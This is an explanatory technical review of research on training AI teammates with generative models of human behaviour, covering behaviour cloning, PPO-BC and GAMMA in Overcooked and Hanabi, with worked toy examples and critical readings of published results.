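# Generative models of human behaviour as a prior for training AI teammates

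## Why AI teammates fail with strangers, and what a human prior is

A generative model of human behaviour is a statistical model that assigns a probability to each action a person might take in a given situation. A program can sample from those probabilities to simulate a person. Researchers use such models to train AI teammates, because an agent that practises only with copies of itself tends to pick up habits that no person shares. A *human prior* is a learned model of how people act that constrains the training of another agent, the *cooperator*, which will later work with people. Most of the research uses cooperative games, where the players share one score and experimenters can record every move.

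### The formal setting

The standard setting is a two-player game, which *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines as follows. At each step, the game is in a state s, one player takes an action a, and the other takes an action b. The game then moves to a new state with a probability that depends on s, a and b, and both players receive the same reward. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. If the cooperator uses policy π and the partner uses policy μ, the expected return V(π, μ) is the average total reward when they play together, usually discounted so that later rewards count slightly less. When players see only part of the state, a policy depends on the player's past observations and actions.

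*Self-play* trains an agent with copies of itself. The algorithm controls both players and searches for the pair of policies with the highest V(π, μ). A *best response* is the policy π that scores highest with a fixed partner μ, or on average over a distribution of partners. In self-play the algorithm can also change the partner's behaviour, which it can't do when the partner is a person.

Self-play works very well in competitive games such as Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small game trees to explain why this success does not extend to cooperation with people. In the competitive tree, an agent that expects perfect play from its opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative tree, the agent chooses the branch worth 8 because it expects its partner to play for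 the same outcome. When the partner makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

Agents trained by self-play can fail even with partners who make no mistakes, because the two may follow different conventions. A *convention* is an arbitrary habit that works only if both partners share it, like driving on the left. Cooperative games often have many equally good pairs of policies, and which pair self-play finds depends on chance in the training run. Researchers use *cross-play*, pairing agents that did not train together, to test how much the agents rely on conventions that only their training partners share.

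*Zero-shot coordination* means working with a new partner without practising together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses the term more narrowly, for agents whose designers may agree beforehand on a training method but not on a strategy. Its example is a game with ten levers, in which two players score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Two strangers who each choose a 1-point lever match one time in nine, so they do far better if both choose the 0.9-point lever, which self-play never selects. When the partner is a person, no one controls how they "trained", and some researchers call that case *ad-hoc teamplay* instead. Much of the later literature uses "zero-shot coordination" for both.

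### Overcooked and Hanabi

Most of the experiments use two games. Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a commercial video game, puts two cooks in a small grid kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. At every step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them, such as an onion dispenser or a counter. Games typically run for 400 steps, and both players see the whole kitchen. If both cooks head for the same square, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024), so two cooks with different ideas about who gives way can block each other indefinitely.

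Scores depend heavily on the kitchen's layout. In Cramped Room, the cooks collide easily. In Asymmetric Advantages, each side of the kitchen has its own strengths. Coordination Ring makes both cooks travel around a narrow loop. Forced Coordination divides the kitchen so that neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions over the counter is more efficient than carrying them around it.

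Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who see everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. The team tries to build a stack from 1 to 5 in each of five colours. The deck has 50 cards, with three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5 per colour. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a rank and identifies every matching card in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and a discard recovers one. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives. The maximum score is 25. Under strict scoring, a team that loses its third life gets 0, while partial scoring lets it keep the points for cards already on the table. Papers differ on which score they report.

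Eight hint tokens are too few to tell everyone everything about their cards, so players also read meaning into the choice of hint. If a teammate points at one red card, they presumably had a reason, and the card is probably playable. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured the extent of this. For each card played, they calculated the probability of failure using only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, then compared it with the actual failure rate. Pairs of people failed 26.2 percentage points less often than predicted. People with AI partners failed 16.4 points less often, and simulated pairs of rule-based agents failed 0.6 points more often. The human pairs came from a website whose community publishes a system of conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller difference. A partner who prefers to hint at playable cards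 also lowers the failure rate below the prediction, even without an agreed code.

### How badly agents do with strangers

In two-player Hanabi, Bard and colleagues' learning agents averaged 20 points or more with copies of themselves. Their scores dropped sharply in cross-play, where agents are paired with others trained separately, and in some cases fell to nearly zero. Hu and colleagues found the same with a stronger algorithm, which averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one cross-play pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

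Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club. With a self-play agent, these people averaged 9.15 points (partial scoring) and lost all three lives in 85% of games. With an agent from other-play, a training method that scrambles the card colours so that the two players cannot agree on an arbitrary colour code, they averaged 15.75 and lost all three lives in 45% of games. Twenty people is a small sample. The self-play agent averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so playing well with similar agents did not ensure that it played well with people.

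An agent may also fail because a stranger leads it into situations it never saw in training, even if their plans don't conflict. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) separated this cause from clashing conventions. They saved states from cross-play games among ten agents, then had each agent start its self-play episodes from those states. The agents never trained together, so they could not form a shared convention; they only encountered a wider range of situations. In Forced Coordination, the average cross-play score rose from 138 to 193, close to the self-play score of 200. In Counter Circuit, it rose from 59 to 140.

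Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures in Overcooked come mostly from unfamiliar states. That looks right for Forced Coordination. In Coordination Ring, the gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 118 points to 71, so conflicting habits may also cause some of the failures there. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a study in which 25 participants followed several distinct conventions in that kitchen. Unfamiliar states and conflicting habits are both forms of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations or partners in the training data and those met in use.

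### Two doors

A toy game shows how knowledge of people can help. Over ten rounds, two players each choose door A or door B without speaking, and the team scores 1 point each time they choose the same door. Suppose 70% of people always choose B and 30% always choose A.

Self-play has two perfect solutions, A and B, and favours neither. An agent that learns A scores 10 with its copy. With a random person, it scores 10 three times in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3. The best fixed response to the population is B, which averages 7. An agent that starts with B and then copies its partner's last choice averages 0.7 in the first round and scores 1 in each of the other nine, for an average total of 9.7.

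Now suppose the designer has to learn the proportions from recorded games. *Behaviour cloning* is supervised learning that predicts the action a person took in a recorded situation. If the clone sees only the current round, it cannot tell the two groups apart, so it learns to choose B with probability 0.7 independently in each round, which nobody in either group does. Against this clone, the copying agent matches with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 after the first round, and its average falls to 5.9.

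| Agent | Average with the real population | Average with the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 3 | 3 |
| Always B | 7 | 7 |
| B first, then copy | 9.7 | 5.9 |
| Random first, then copy | 9.5 | 5.7 |

A designer who trusted the clone would reject the best agent in the table. The clone matches the average over people but doesn't capture that each person is consistent. A clone that also received the earlier rounds as input could learn to keep choosing the same door. Another fix is to add a *latent variable*, an unobserved number or vector z that represents a partner's style or skill and stays fixed through the game.

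In the last row, an agent with no knowledge of people that simply copies its partner averages 9.5, so knowledge of the population adds only 0.2 points for an agent that adapts. That knowledge helps more when early mistakes do serious damage, as in Hanabi, where three wrong plays end the game, or when the partner's habit is hard to infer from a single move.

### Where a model of people can enter

A model of people can serve as a *partner model*, which generates a teammate's actions while the cooperator trains. The cooperator learns a best response to it by reinforcement learning, or trial and error for reward. The partner model may be a single clone, as in Carroll and colleagues' work, or a distribution over styles z, as in Liang and colleagues' GAMMA. With a distribution D, the cooperator is trained to maximise the average of V(π, μ_z) over styles z drawn from D.

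In the strict Bayesian sense, a prior is a probability distribution over something unknown, which Bayes' rule then combines with evidence. The distribution D qualifies if it describes which partner the cooperator is likely to meet. Training can produce the effect of Bayes' rule without anyone writing the rule down. For example, a cooperator with memory that trains against the 70/30 population can discover the copying strategy because it earns more reward. A single clone is a prior only in the loose sense of an assumption built in before play, because it expresses no uncertainty about who the partner is.

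A model of people can also serve as an *anchor policy*, a human-like policy that a penalty keeps the cooperator's own policy near. The difference between the two is usually measured by the *KL divergence*, which for probability distributions p and q is the sum over actions of p times the logarithm of p/q. It is zero when the distributions are equal, and swapping p and q generally changes the value. If the anchor chooses B 70% of the time, the divergence of "always B" from it is log(1/0.7), about 0.36, and that of "always A" is log(1/0.3), about 1.20. A small penalty therefore breaks the tie in self-play in favour of B, the door most people use.

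Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed for language models that reinforcement learning with such a penalty approximates a Bayesian posterior. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the posterior as proportional to π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β), where π₀ is the original model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. The anchor therefore has the mathematical form of a prior. But a reward takes the place of evidence in this update, whereas updating a belief about people would require observations of people. The result is a way to behave, and the cooperator learns nothing about its partner from the update.

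The last place to use a human prior is during play, as the agent's initial belief about its current partner. This is a prior in the textbook sense. Suppose people in the door game take the wrong door one time in ten. The agent starts with a probability of 0.7 that its partner is a B person, then sees the partner choose A. The probability that the partner is an A person and chooses A is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability that the partner is a B person and chooses A by mistake is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The probability that the partner is an A person is now 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79, so the agent should switch to A. If 95% of the population were B people, the same observation would raise that probability to only 0.32, and the agent should stay with B. The practical difficulty, as Liang and colleagues note, is that earlier methods for this kind of inference required a predefined list of every partner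 policy the agent might meet.

The same model can serve these uses. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained a behavioural clone on a small set of human Hanabi games. They then trained one agent as a best response to the clone, and another with a KL penalty that kept it close to a clone.

### How human the models are

Many models called human priors were trained on little or no human data. GAMMA's partner model can be trained on records of play by humans, simulated agents, or both. Fictitious co-play, a common source of simulated partners, collects self-play agents from separate training runs, along with earlier, less skilled versions of each. These agents differ in skill and convention, but all of them were trained only to maximize the game's reward.

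People also have preferences that an AI's simulated training partners may lack. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a version of Overcooked with tomatoes as well as onions, and a player who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. A cooperator trained with fictitious co-play still added onions to the player's tomato soup, which made the soup worthless. Training with more simulated partners of the same kind would not have helped, because none of them prefers one ingredient to another.

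Even *human proxies*, the models that take the place of people when researchers evaluate agents, are partly synthetic. Dizdarević and colleagues built theirs for two-player Hanabi by training clones on 101,096 human games and then improving them through self-play, with a KL penalty to keep them human-like. All of the human games follow one family of published conventions.

### Three kinds of generalisation

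A human prior is useful only if it holds for something outside its data, and claims that it "generalises" can mean quite different things.

**New people, known task.** The data come from some people playing Counter Circuit, and the cooperator meets other people in the same kitchen. The model has to cover the range of human habits in that kitchen. In the door game, the model fails if the newcomers are mostly A people.

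Frequencies of past actions are not enough to predict **known kinds of people in a new task**, such as the same population in a kitchen where nobody's behaviour has been recorded. If 70% of people choose door B, a model can't use that figure to predict their choice in a building with three doors unless it has also captured why they choose B, for instance because it is on the right.

When both the people and the task are new, the model can be wrong about the people, the task, or how the two interact, and a poor score isn't enough to tell which.

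Success in one case is weak evidence for the others. Carroll and colleagues fitted separate clones for each kitchen layout, so they tested their agents with new people only on known layouts. Dizdarević and colleagues use only standard Hanabi in their challenge, with proxies in place of new people, and leave rule variants to future work.

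## Training against one imitated human

The oldest way to train a cooperator on human data is to build one partner model from recorded games and search for a best response to it. This method comes from the Overcooked study by Carroll and colleagues. Researchers call the resulting agent BR-BC, for "best response to behaviour cloning", or PPO-BC, where PPO stands for proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

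### The recipe step by step

Training against one imitated human begins with recordings of people playing together. Carroll and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 time steps long, and discarded games that scored below roughly what one person could earn alone. Each game gives two records, one per player.

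Next, they trained a clone for each kitchen. The clone is a small neural network that takes a description of the current state and gives a probability for each of the six actions. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log μ̂(a|s) over the recorded moves, where μ̂(a|s) is the clone's probability for the action a that the person took in state s. Because they had so few games, the researchers described each state with 64 hand-chosen features, such as the position of the nearest onion relative to the player. The clones still got stuck at times, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that makes a clone act at random once it has stood in the same position for three steps.

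They then froze the clone and put it into the game as the second cook. Because a frozen clone's action probabilities depend only on the state, the cooperator can treat it as part of the environment, like a pot. This turns the two-player game into a one-player game, in which PPO searches for the policy π with the highest V(π, μ̂).

In most kitchens, agents that trained with a competent clone from the start never learned to cook and let the clone earn the points. The researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can score alone, they used the clone from the start.

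### Results with proxies and with people

Carroll and colleagues used half of each kitchen's games to train the clone and the other half to train a human proxy for simulated tests. They compared PPO-BC with a self-play agent, the clone itself as the AI teammate, and an agent from population-based training. Population-based training trains several agents together and replaces the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. With the proxy as partner, the self-play and population-based agents struggled to match even the clone. PPO-BC beat both and came closer to the score of an agent trained with the proxy itself.

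The simulated test was easy because the clone and the proxy had the same design and learned from the same pool of games. The authors acknowledge that the clone was probably closer to the proxy than to any real person. They also tried a planning algorithm in place of reinforcement learning, but it did well only when it had the exact model of its partner. When it used the clone as its model but played with the proxy, the planner and the proxy got stuck in loops.

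In the test with people, 60 participants each played all five kitchens with one of three agents. PPO-BC scored higher than the self-play and population-based agents in three kitchens and about level with the better of them in the other two. Overall, it did significantly better than self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01). The researchers had excluded 41 games from this analysis because the participant did nothing or seemed to be testing the AI, for instance by getting in its way. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = .06). They removed similar numbers from each group (15, 11 and 15), so the exclusions don't obviously favour PPO-BC, but the evidence for an advantage over self-play is modest.

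The gain was smaller with people than with the proxy, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept to one route to the serving counter even when the other cook stood in the way, and participants learned to move. The proxy does not learn, and neither does the clone that PPO-BC trains with, so PPO-BC cannot discover in training what an adaptive partner can do.

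The authors' impressions of the games suggest why PPO-BC did better. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots and waited there while the person filled the other, whereas PPO-BC used both. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agent usually played as if both players would go round in the same direction, and it kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. PPO-BC kept to its own route when carrying a plate to a finished soup, but tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

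It is less clear that the human data caused this. A clone is more erratic than a self-play partner, so the cooperator sees more varied situations in training, and that alone might help. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, because population-based training should also make an agent more robust, yet it failed too. Gessler and colleagues' later experiment with a wider range of starting states makes the explanation harder to dismiss, though the unfamiliar partners were other AI agents. A cleaner test would compare PPO-BC with a cooperator whose training partner was just as erratic but had not learned from human data.

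Later researchers adopted PPO-BC as a baseline but disagree about how strong it is. Strouse and colleagues reported that fictitious co-play beat it without any human data, while Liang and colleagues later reported a result in PPO-BC's favour.

### Where the clone goes wrong

A clone that sees only the current state, like the one in the door game, merges the players it imitates into one average player. If player i takes action a in state s with probability μᵢ(a|s), the clone learns the weighted average Σᵢ wᵢ(s)·μᵢ(a|s), where wᵢ(s) is the share of recorded visits to s that came from player i.

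A clone averages players' skill in the same way. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a clone on about 235,000 two-player Hanabi games from BoardGameArena. They point out that when most recorded players have intermediate skill, a clone tends to play at an intermediate level, so a cooperator that trains with it gets little practice with strong players. Their clone uses the history of the game so far, but it has none on the first move.

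Small errors also compound. Suppose a clone picks a wrong action with probability ε in the kinds of situation that its data cover. One wrong action can lead to a situation that no recorded player was ever in, where the clone is more likely to go wrong again. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the game's length. In the notation used here, the bound is

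J(μ̂) ≤ J(μ) + T²ε,

where μ is the policy of the person, μ̂ is the clone, T is the number of steps, and J is the expected total cost when each step costs between 0 and 1.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal argument that the loss grows with the square of the game's length. The clone makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Summed over t, the expected loss is roughly εT²/2 when errors are rare. With one error per thousand steps, a clone would lose about 19 steps on average in a 200-step game and about 71 in a 400-step game, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss. A clone that recovered immediately from every error would lose an average of 0.2 steps in the shorter game and 0.4 in the longer one.

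The bound describes the worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems show this quadratic growth. In a kitchen, though, a wrong turn often wastes only a step or two. The damage is serious when the clone can't recover by itself, as when two clones keep walking into each other. In another respect, the bound is too optimistic for this recipe, because it assumes that only the clone's own errors take it away from the situations in its data. A cooperator in training makes moves that no human teammate made, so it can put the clone in an unfamiliar situation before the clone has made any mistake.

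Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger. The clone plays, an expert gives the correct action for the situations it reached, and the clone trains again with these examples added to its data. Under suitable conditions, the clone's total error then grows only in proportion to the game's length. Carroll and colleagues suggest a version for cooperation, in which people periodically play with the current version of the AI teammate and the clone learns from those games too. This requires researchers to bring people back for every round.

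Finally, clones often play worse than the people they copy. In three of the five kitchens, most of Carroll and colleagues' clones scored about as well when paired with themselves as an average person did, but in the other two, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, they scored much lower. Carroll and colleagues think PPO-BC did less well with people in those two kitchens because it had learned to play with a much less capable partner.

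Hu and colleagues' Hanabi clone scored 19.72 when playing with itself, while the human games averaged 15.88. In earlier work they cite, clones did clearly worse than the average player in their data. Hu and colleagues attribute their clone's higher score partly to having it always take its most probable action. A clone that samples from its probabilities also reproduces people's occasional blunders. Removing the blunders makes the clone a better player, but not a better model of any one person. In games held out from training, the clone's top choice matched the human move 64% of the time.

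### What the best response learns from the clone

An inaccurate partner model would be less of a problem if its errors affected every cooperator equally. They don't, because training searches for whatever scores well with the clone. Write the score with the clone as

V(π, μ̂) = V(π, μ) + e(π),

where V(π, μ) is the score with real people and e(π) is the amount by which the clone overstates it. A policy can reach the top of the search because it works well with people or because e(π) is large, and the harder the algorithm searches, the more policies of the second sort it can find.

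Suppose a Hanabi player can signal a playable card in two ways. People understand the usual hint 90% of the time, and so does the clone. The other hint never appears in the data, but the clone happens to respond to it by playing the right card 95% of the time, while a person would do so 20% of the time. The best response to the clone therefore gives the unfamiliar hint, which succeeds five percentage points more often than the usual one in training but seventy points less often with people. Hu and colleagues describe this danger and add that such play may confuse people enough to change how they normally play, or even make them quit.

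Their best response to the clone, trained for score alone with no penalty for unusual play, averaged 23.19 points with the clone, while the clone averaged 19.72 when paired with itself. Their improved agent scored about as high only with much stronger partner models, and they take this as a hint that the best response "may be overfitting to the imperfect human model."

The gap could arise without overfitting, because a best response should score at least as well with the clone as the clone does with itself, and a strong player can legitimately help a weaker one, for example by giving safer hints. Games with people are more informative. Hu and colleagues invited experts to play repeatedly with BR-BC, and these pairs averaged 21.21 points over 111 games. BR-BC therefore scored two points less with experts than with the clone, which plays worse than they do. In a separate experiment, experts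 paired with other experts averaged 23.14. Overfitting would explain the shortfall, but so would a difference in conventions, since expert players tend to use websites other than the one that supplied the data.

BR-BC still played reasonably well with strangers. In single games with 56 testers, from newcomers to experts, it averaged 16.73 points, while human experts paired with the same group averaged 14.54. The standard errors are 1.27 and 1.47, so the difference could be due to chance. But any quirks BR-BC had learned did not make it clearly worse than a skilled person at playing with someone new. Hu and colleagues built another agent, piKL3, to fix the faults of both the clone and the best response by keeping training close to human play.

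### Starting the clone from good play

Another approach is to give the clone a better starting point. A neural network normally starts with random weights, so before training it predicts nearly random behaviour. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) describe this as a prior belief that people act at random. People usually act closer to optimally than that, so they start from a network that already plays well and use human data to teach it how people fall short.

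They first trained an agent in self-play on randomly generated 7-by-5 kitchens, drawn from about ten trillion possible layouts. They copied its weights into the clone and continued training the clone on recorded games, one 400-step game in each of 40 kitchens. In one variant, they froze every layer except the last, so the data could change only how the network turns its existing representation of the game into actions. They then trained a best response to the finished clone across the same full range of generated kitchens.

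The tests used five kitchens whose recorded games were not in the clones' training data. A plain clone, trained on the same games from random weights, made no deliveries in any of them. The clones that started from self-play delivered soup, and their scores were much closer to those of the player they imitated. They also did not need hand-chosen features, which would be hard to design for so many layouts.

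Yang and colleagues claim to need vastly less data. Their recordings came to about 32,000 steps for the whole family of kitchens, counting each player separately, whereas earlier work had used roughly 24,000 for a single layout. But they compared the two kinds of multi-kitchen clone at only one data size, so the experiment doesn't show how many more games a plain clone would need to catch up.

Starting from self-play made the clones competent in new kitchens but did not make them better at predicting the player's actions. Cross-entropy in the test kitchens, where lower is better, was 1.60 for the plain clone, 1.70 for the clone that started from self-play and 1.61 for the variant with frozen layers. The plain clone got its score largely by overestimating how often the player would wait, which was the most common action. All three were poor predictors by this measure, since a rule that ignored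 the kitchen and always gave "wait" a probability of one half and each other action one tenth would score about 1.50, assuming natural logarithms.

They were still more useful training partners than the plain clone. Best responses to them scored highest in almost all of the test kitchens, though sometimes by slim margins. The best response to the plain clone did worse than ordinary self-play, so training with a bad enough human model can be worse than training without one.

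The tests used a simulated player instead of real people, both to produce the recorded games and as the partner in the final evaluation. It picked its next task greedily, planned its moves without error and waited at random on half of all steps. Yang and colleagues argue that it scored far enough below the optimum to be a fair test. But its only weaknesses were its greedy choice of tasks and its slowness, so it suited a method that assumes people are nearly optimal. Simulated players with noisier choices gave similar results in preliminary runs. The study is therefore evidence about how the method works with a known partner in new kitchens of the same family, but not about how it would work with people whose plans differ from the optimal one.

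## Training against a learned distribution of partners

A cooperator trained with a single clone practises with only one partner, an average of everyone in the data. GAMMA (Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation), the method of Liang and colleagues, replaces the clone with a model that can generate many partners, each of which keeps its own style for a whole game. The model is a human prior only when its training data include games played by people.

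### How recorded games become partners

GAMMA's partner model is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder takes a recorded game τ and outputs a probability distribution q(z|τ) over the latent variable z, a list of 16 numbers. The decoder takes a z drawn from that distribution and the game's history hₜ so far, and outputs the probability p(aₜ|z, hₜ) of each action the player might take next. No one labels the players or decides what the 16 numbers should mean. Because the encoder takes the whole recording, including moves the decoder has yet to predict, z can carry information that helps predict those moves, such as the player's preferred route or pace.

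For each recording, training maximises

E[Σₜ log p(aₜ|z, hₜ)] − β · KL(q(z|τ) ‖ N(0, I)),

where the expectation is over z drawn from q(z|τ). The first term is high when the decoder predicts the player's moves well. The second is a penalty on the distance between the encoder's distribution and N(0, I), the standard normal distribution, in which each of the 16 numbers independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Liang and colleagues' paper prints a plus sign before the KL term, which would reward the encoder for moving away from the normal distribution. That must be a slip, because the paper calls β a penalty coefficient. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, give the same objective with a minus sign.

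The penalty is needed because GAMMA later draws z at random. Without it, the encoder could give each game its own value of z, far from the others. The decoder would be trained only on those values, so a random z would probably produce nonsense. The penalty makes the games' distributions overlap and roughly fill the region that random draws come from.

In one dimension, if the encoder gives a game a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the KL divergence is ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). The divergence is 2 for a game with m = 2 and s = 1, and 0 for a game with m = 0 and s = 1. But if the encoder gave every game that second distribution, z would carry no information about the player. The weight β controls how strongly training penalises the divergence. Liang and colleagues raised β gradually from 0 to 1 and, in almost every case, chose the version of the model with a divergence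 near 32.

In the door game, the encoder would need only a single number. It could place A people below −0.52 and B people above it, which splits a standard normal distribution 30/70. Each sampled partner would then choose the same door in all ten rounds, so the cooperator could learn the copying strategy that had looked bad with the plain clone.

### The training loop

To model a simulated population, Liang and colleagues pair its agents with one another, record 100,000 games, and train the autoencoder on 70% of them, keeping the rest to check it. They then freeze the decoder and train the cooperator as follows:

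1. Draw z from N(0, I).
2. Play a 400-step game in which the decoder chooses the partner's actions, using this z and the history. The value of z stays fixed until the game ends.
3. Update the cooperator with PPO.
4. Draw a new z and start again.

In practice, 200 games run at once. Training on simulated data lasts 100 million steps, or about 250,000 games, nearly all with a different z. The cooperator's objective is the expected return over these partners,

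J(π) = E_{z∼N(0, I)}[V(π, μ_z)],

where μ_z is the decoder's policy for a given z.

The program keeps z fixed during a game, because drawing a new z at every step would make the partner as inconsistent as the clone in the door game. A fixed z also lets the cooperator use its memory to work out what sort of partner it has, although it never sees z. Liang and colleagues also tried giving the cooperator z directly. This sped up learning at first, but the score fell as training went on, apparently because the cooperator came to rely on quirks of the encoder.

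Because the objective is an average over partners, the cooperator can score well even if it plays badly with rare ones. If 2% of the sampled partners play in some unusual way and the rest are all alike, failing completely with the unusual ones lowers the score by only 2%. This is a problem if the unusual partners are the ones who resemble people.

### Moving the samples towards people

Human-adaptive sampling addresses this problem with a small number of human games, which Liang and colleagues assume to be between 20 and 50. For Counter Circuit, they used the 15 long games that Carroll and colleagues published, equivalent to about 45 games of standard length. For a second kitchen, they recorded 38 games of about 400 steps each. They first train the autoencoder on a simulated population, then continue training it on the human games (*fine-tuning*). The encoder maps each human game to a value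 of z, and the training loop draws partners from a distribution centred on the mean of those values instead of on zero.

Suppose z is a single number and human play corresponds to z = 2. A standard normal distribution puts 6% of its samples within half a unit of 2. Centring the distribution on 2, with the same spread, raises that share to 38%, so the cooperator gets about six times as much practice with partners who play roughly as people do.

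That leaves less practice with other partners, and a mean can misrepresent a mixed population. Suppose B people, 70% of the population, are at z = 2, and A people, the other 30%, are at −2. The mean is 0.8, where nobody plays. Recentring there raises the share of samples above 1.5 from 7% to 24%, but cuts the share below −1.5 from 7% to 1%. The cooperator then gets only about 1% of its practice with partners like the A people, who are 30% of those it will meet. A distribution with two peaks would avoid this, though 20 to 50 games may be too few to find the peaks reliably.

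The results of fine-tuning on so few games also depend on how it is done. In an early round of tests with people, Liang and colleagues compared fine-tuning the whole autoencoder with fine-tuning only the decoder. Full fine-tuning scored 92 in Counter Circuit but only 34 in the second kitchen, where decoder-only fine-tuning scored 104. They attribute the low score to overfitting, and a stronger KL penalty later brought full fine-tuning roughly level with decoder-only fine-tuning.

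### The study with people

For the main test, Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. The participants played 60-second games with nine different agents in random order. Each game used one of five copies of the agent, trained from different random seeds. The researchers chose the two kitchens with the most ways to cooperate, Counter Circuit and a new one called Multi-Strategy Counter, which adds tomatoes to a similar layout. In the new kitchen, a team can make onion or tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the pot.

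The study used three simulated populations. FCP is the fictitious co-play population, MEP rewards agents for differing from one another, and CoMeDi looks for agents that play well with copies of themselves but poorly with the others. For each population, one cooperator trained with the agents directly and another trained with a GAMMA model of them. Two more cooperators used only human data, one training with a single clone (PPO-BC) and the other with a GAMMA model. The ninth cooperator used human-adaptive sampling, with both the MEP population and human games. In the table, the score before each arrow is from training with the original partners, and the score after it is from training with the GAMMA model.

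| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | p | Multi-Strategy Counter | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 26 → 58 | < .001 | 34 → 65 | < .001 |
| CoMeDi | 57 → 72 | < .001 | 27 → 35 | .003 |
| MEP | 76 → 81 | .64 | 64 → 88 | < .001 |
| Human games only | 54 → 60 | .010 | 85 → 78 | .075 |
| MEP and human games, human-adaptive | 91 | | 93 | |

Modelling a simulated population helped in nearly every case. With the MEP population, it raised the score from 64 to 88, an improvement of 38%. At the usual 20 points per delivery, that is a little more than one extra soup per minute. The same change in Counter Circuit added only five points, and the difference was not significant. FCP, the weakest population in Counter Circuit, gained the most there.

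The results with human data were less consistent. In Multi-Strategy Counter, the single clone was the best baseline, well ahead of every cooperator that trained directly with simulated agents. Strouse and colleagues had found the opposite, but in simpler kitchens. A GAMMA model that learned from human games alone beat the clone in Counter Circuit but scored lower in Multi-Strategy Counter, though not significantly. Liang and colleagues attributed this to the shortage of human games. An autoencoder has to learn how players differ as well as how to play, and a few dozen games may not be enough for both.

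In the paper's results table, the human-adaptive agent beat the best baseline in Counter Circuit, MEP, by 20% (p < .001). In Multi-Strategy Counter, it beat the best baseline, PPO-BC, by 9%, which was not significant (p = .43). The paper's headline claim is that the agent beat the most competitive baselines by 60% and 43%, but the 60% is its margin over CoMeDi in Counter Circuit, and the 43% is close to its margin over MEP in Multi-Strategy Counter.

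Comparing the human-adaptive agent with the GAMMA agent built on MEP gives a better measure of the value of a human prior, though the paper does not test this comparison. Both agents started from the same simulated population, but only the human-adaptive agent also used human games. It scored 10 points more in Counter Circuit and 5 more in Multi-Strategy Counter. Going by the reported standard errors, the first difference is probably real and the second could easily be chance. Most of the 29-point gain over MEP in Multi-Strategy Counter therefore came from modelling the simulated agents, which needs no human data.

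Those standard errors may be too small. If each of the 80 people played one game with each agent, a t-test on the reported means and standard errors would give a p-value of roughly 10⁻⁴² for the FCP comparison in Counter Circuit. The paper reports 10⁻⁶⁹, possibly because the analysis treated several measurements from the same game as independent. The largest differences would still be significant after a correction, but one like 54 against 60 might not be.

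Tests with a human proxy would not have shown the advantage of human-adaptive sampling. The human-adaptive agent scored 91 with people in Counter Circuit, compared with 54 for PPO-BC, but it ended up no better than PPO-BC with the proxy, which closely resembles PPO-BC's training partner.

The participants' comments fit the idea that GAMMA agents adapt within a game. One person noticed that after they began putting onions on the counter to save time, the agent did the same. In an example on Liang and colleagues' project page, the cooperator begins by both passing onions over the counter and carrying them to the pot, then settles on whichever suits the person's play. A baseline agent in the same kitchen keeps to one route and ignores the onions the person leaves for it. The researchers picked these games, so they don't show how common the difference is. People also changed during the study.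 About half described themselves as Overcooked novices, and scores rose from one game to the next, but the random order of agents should balance this out.

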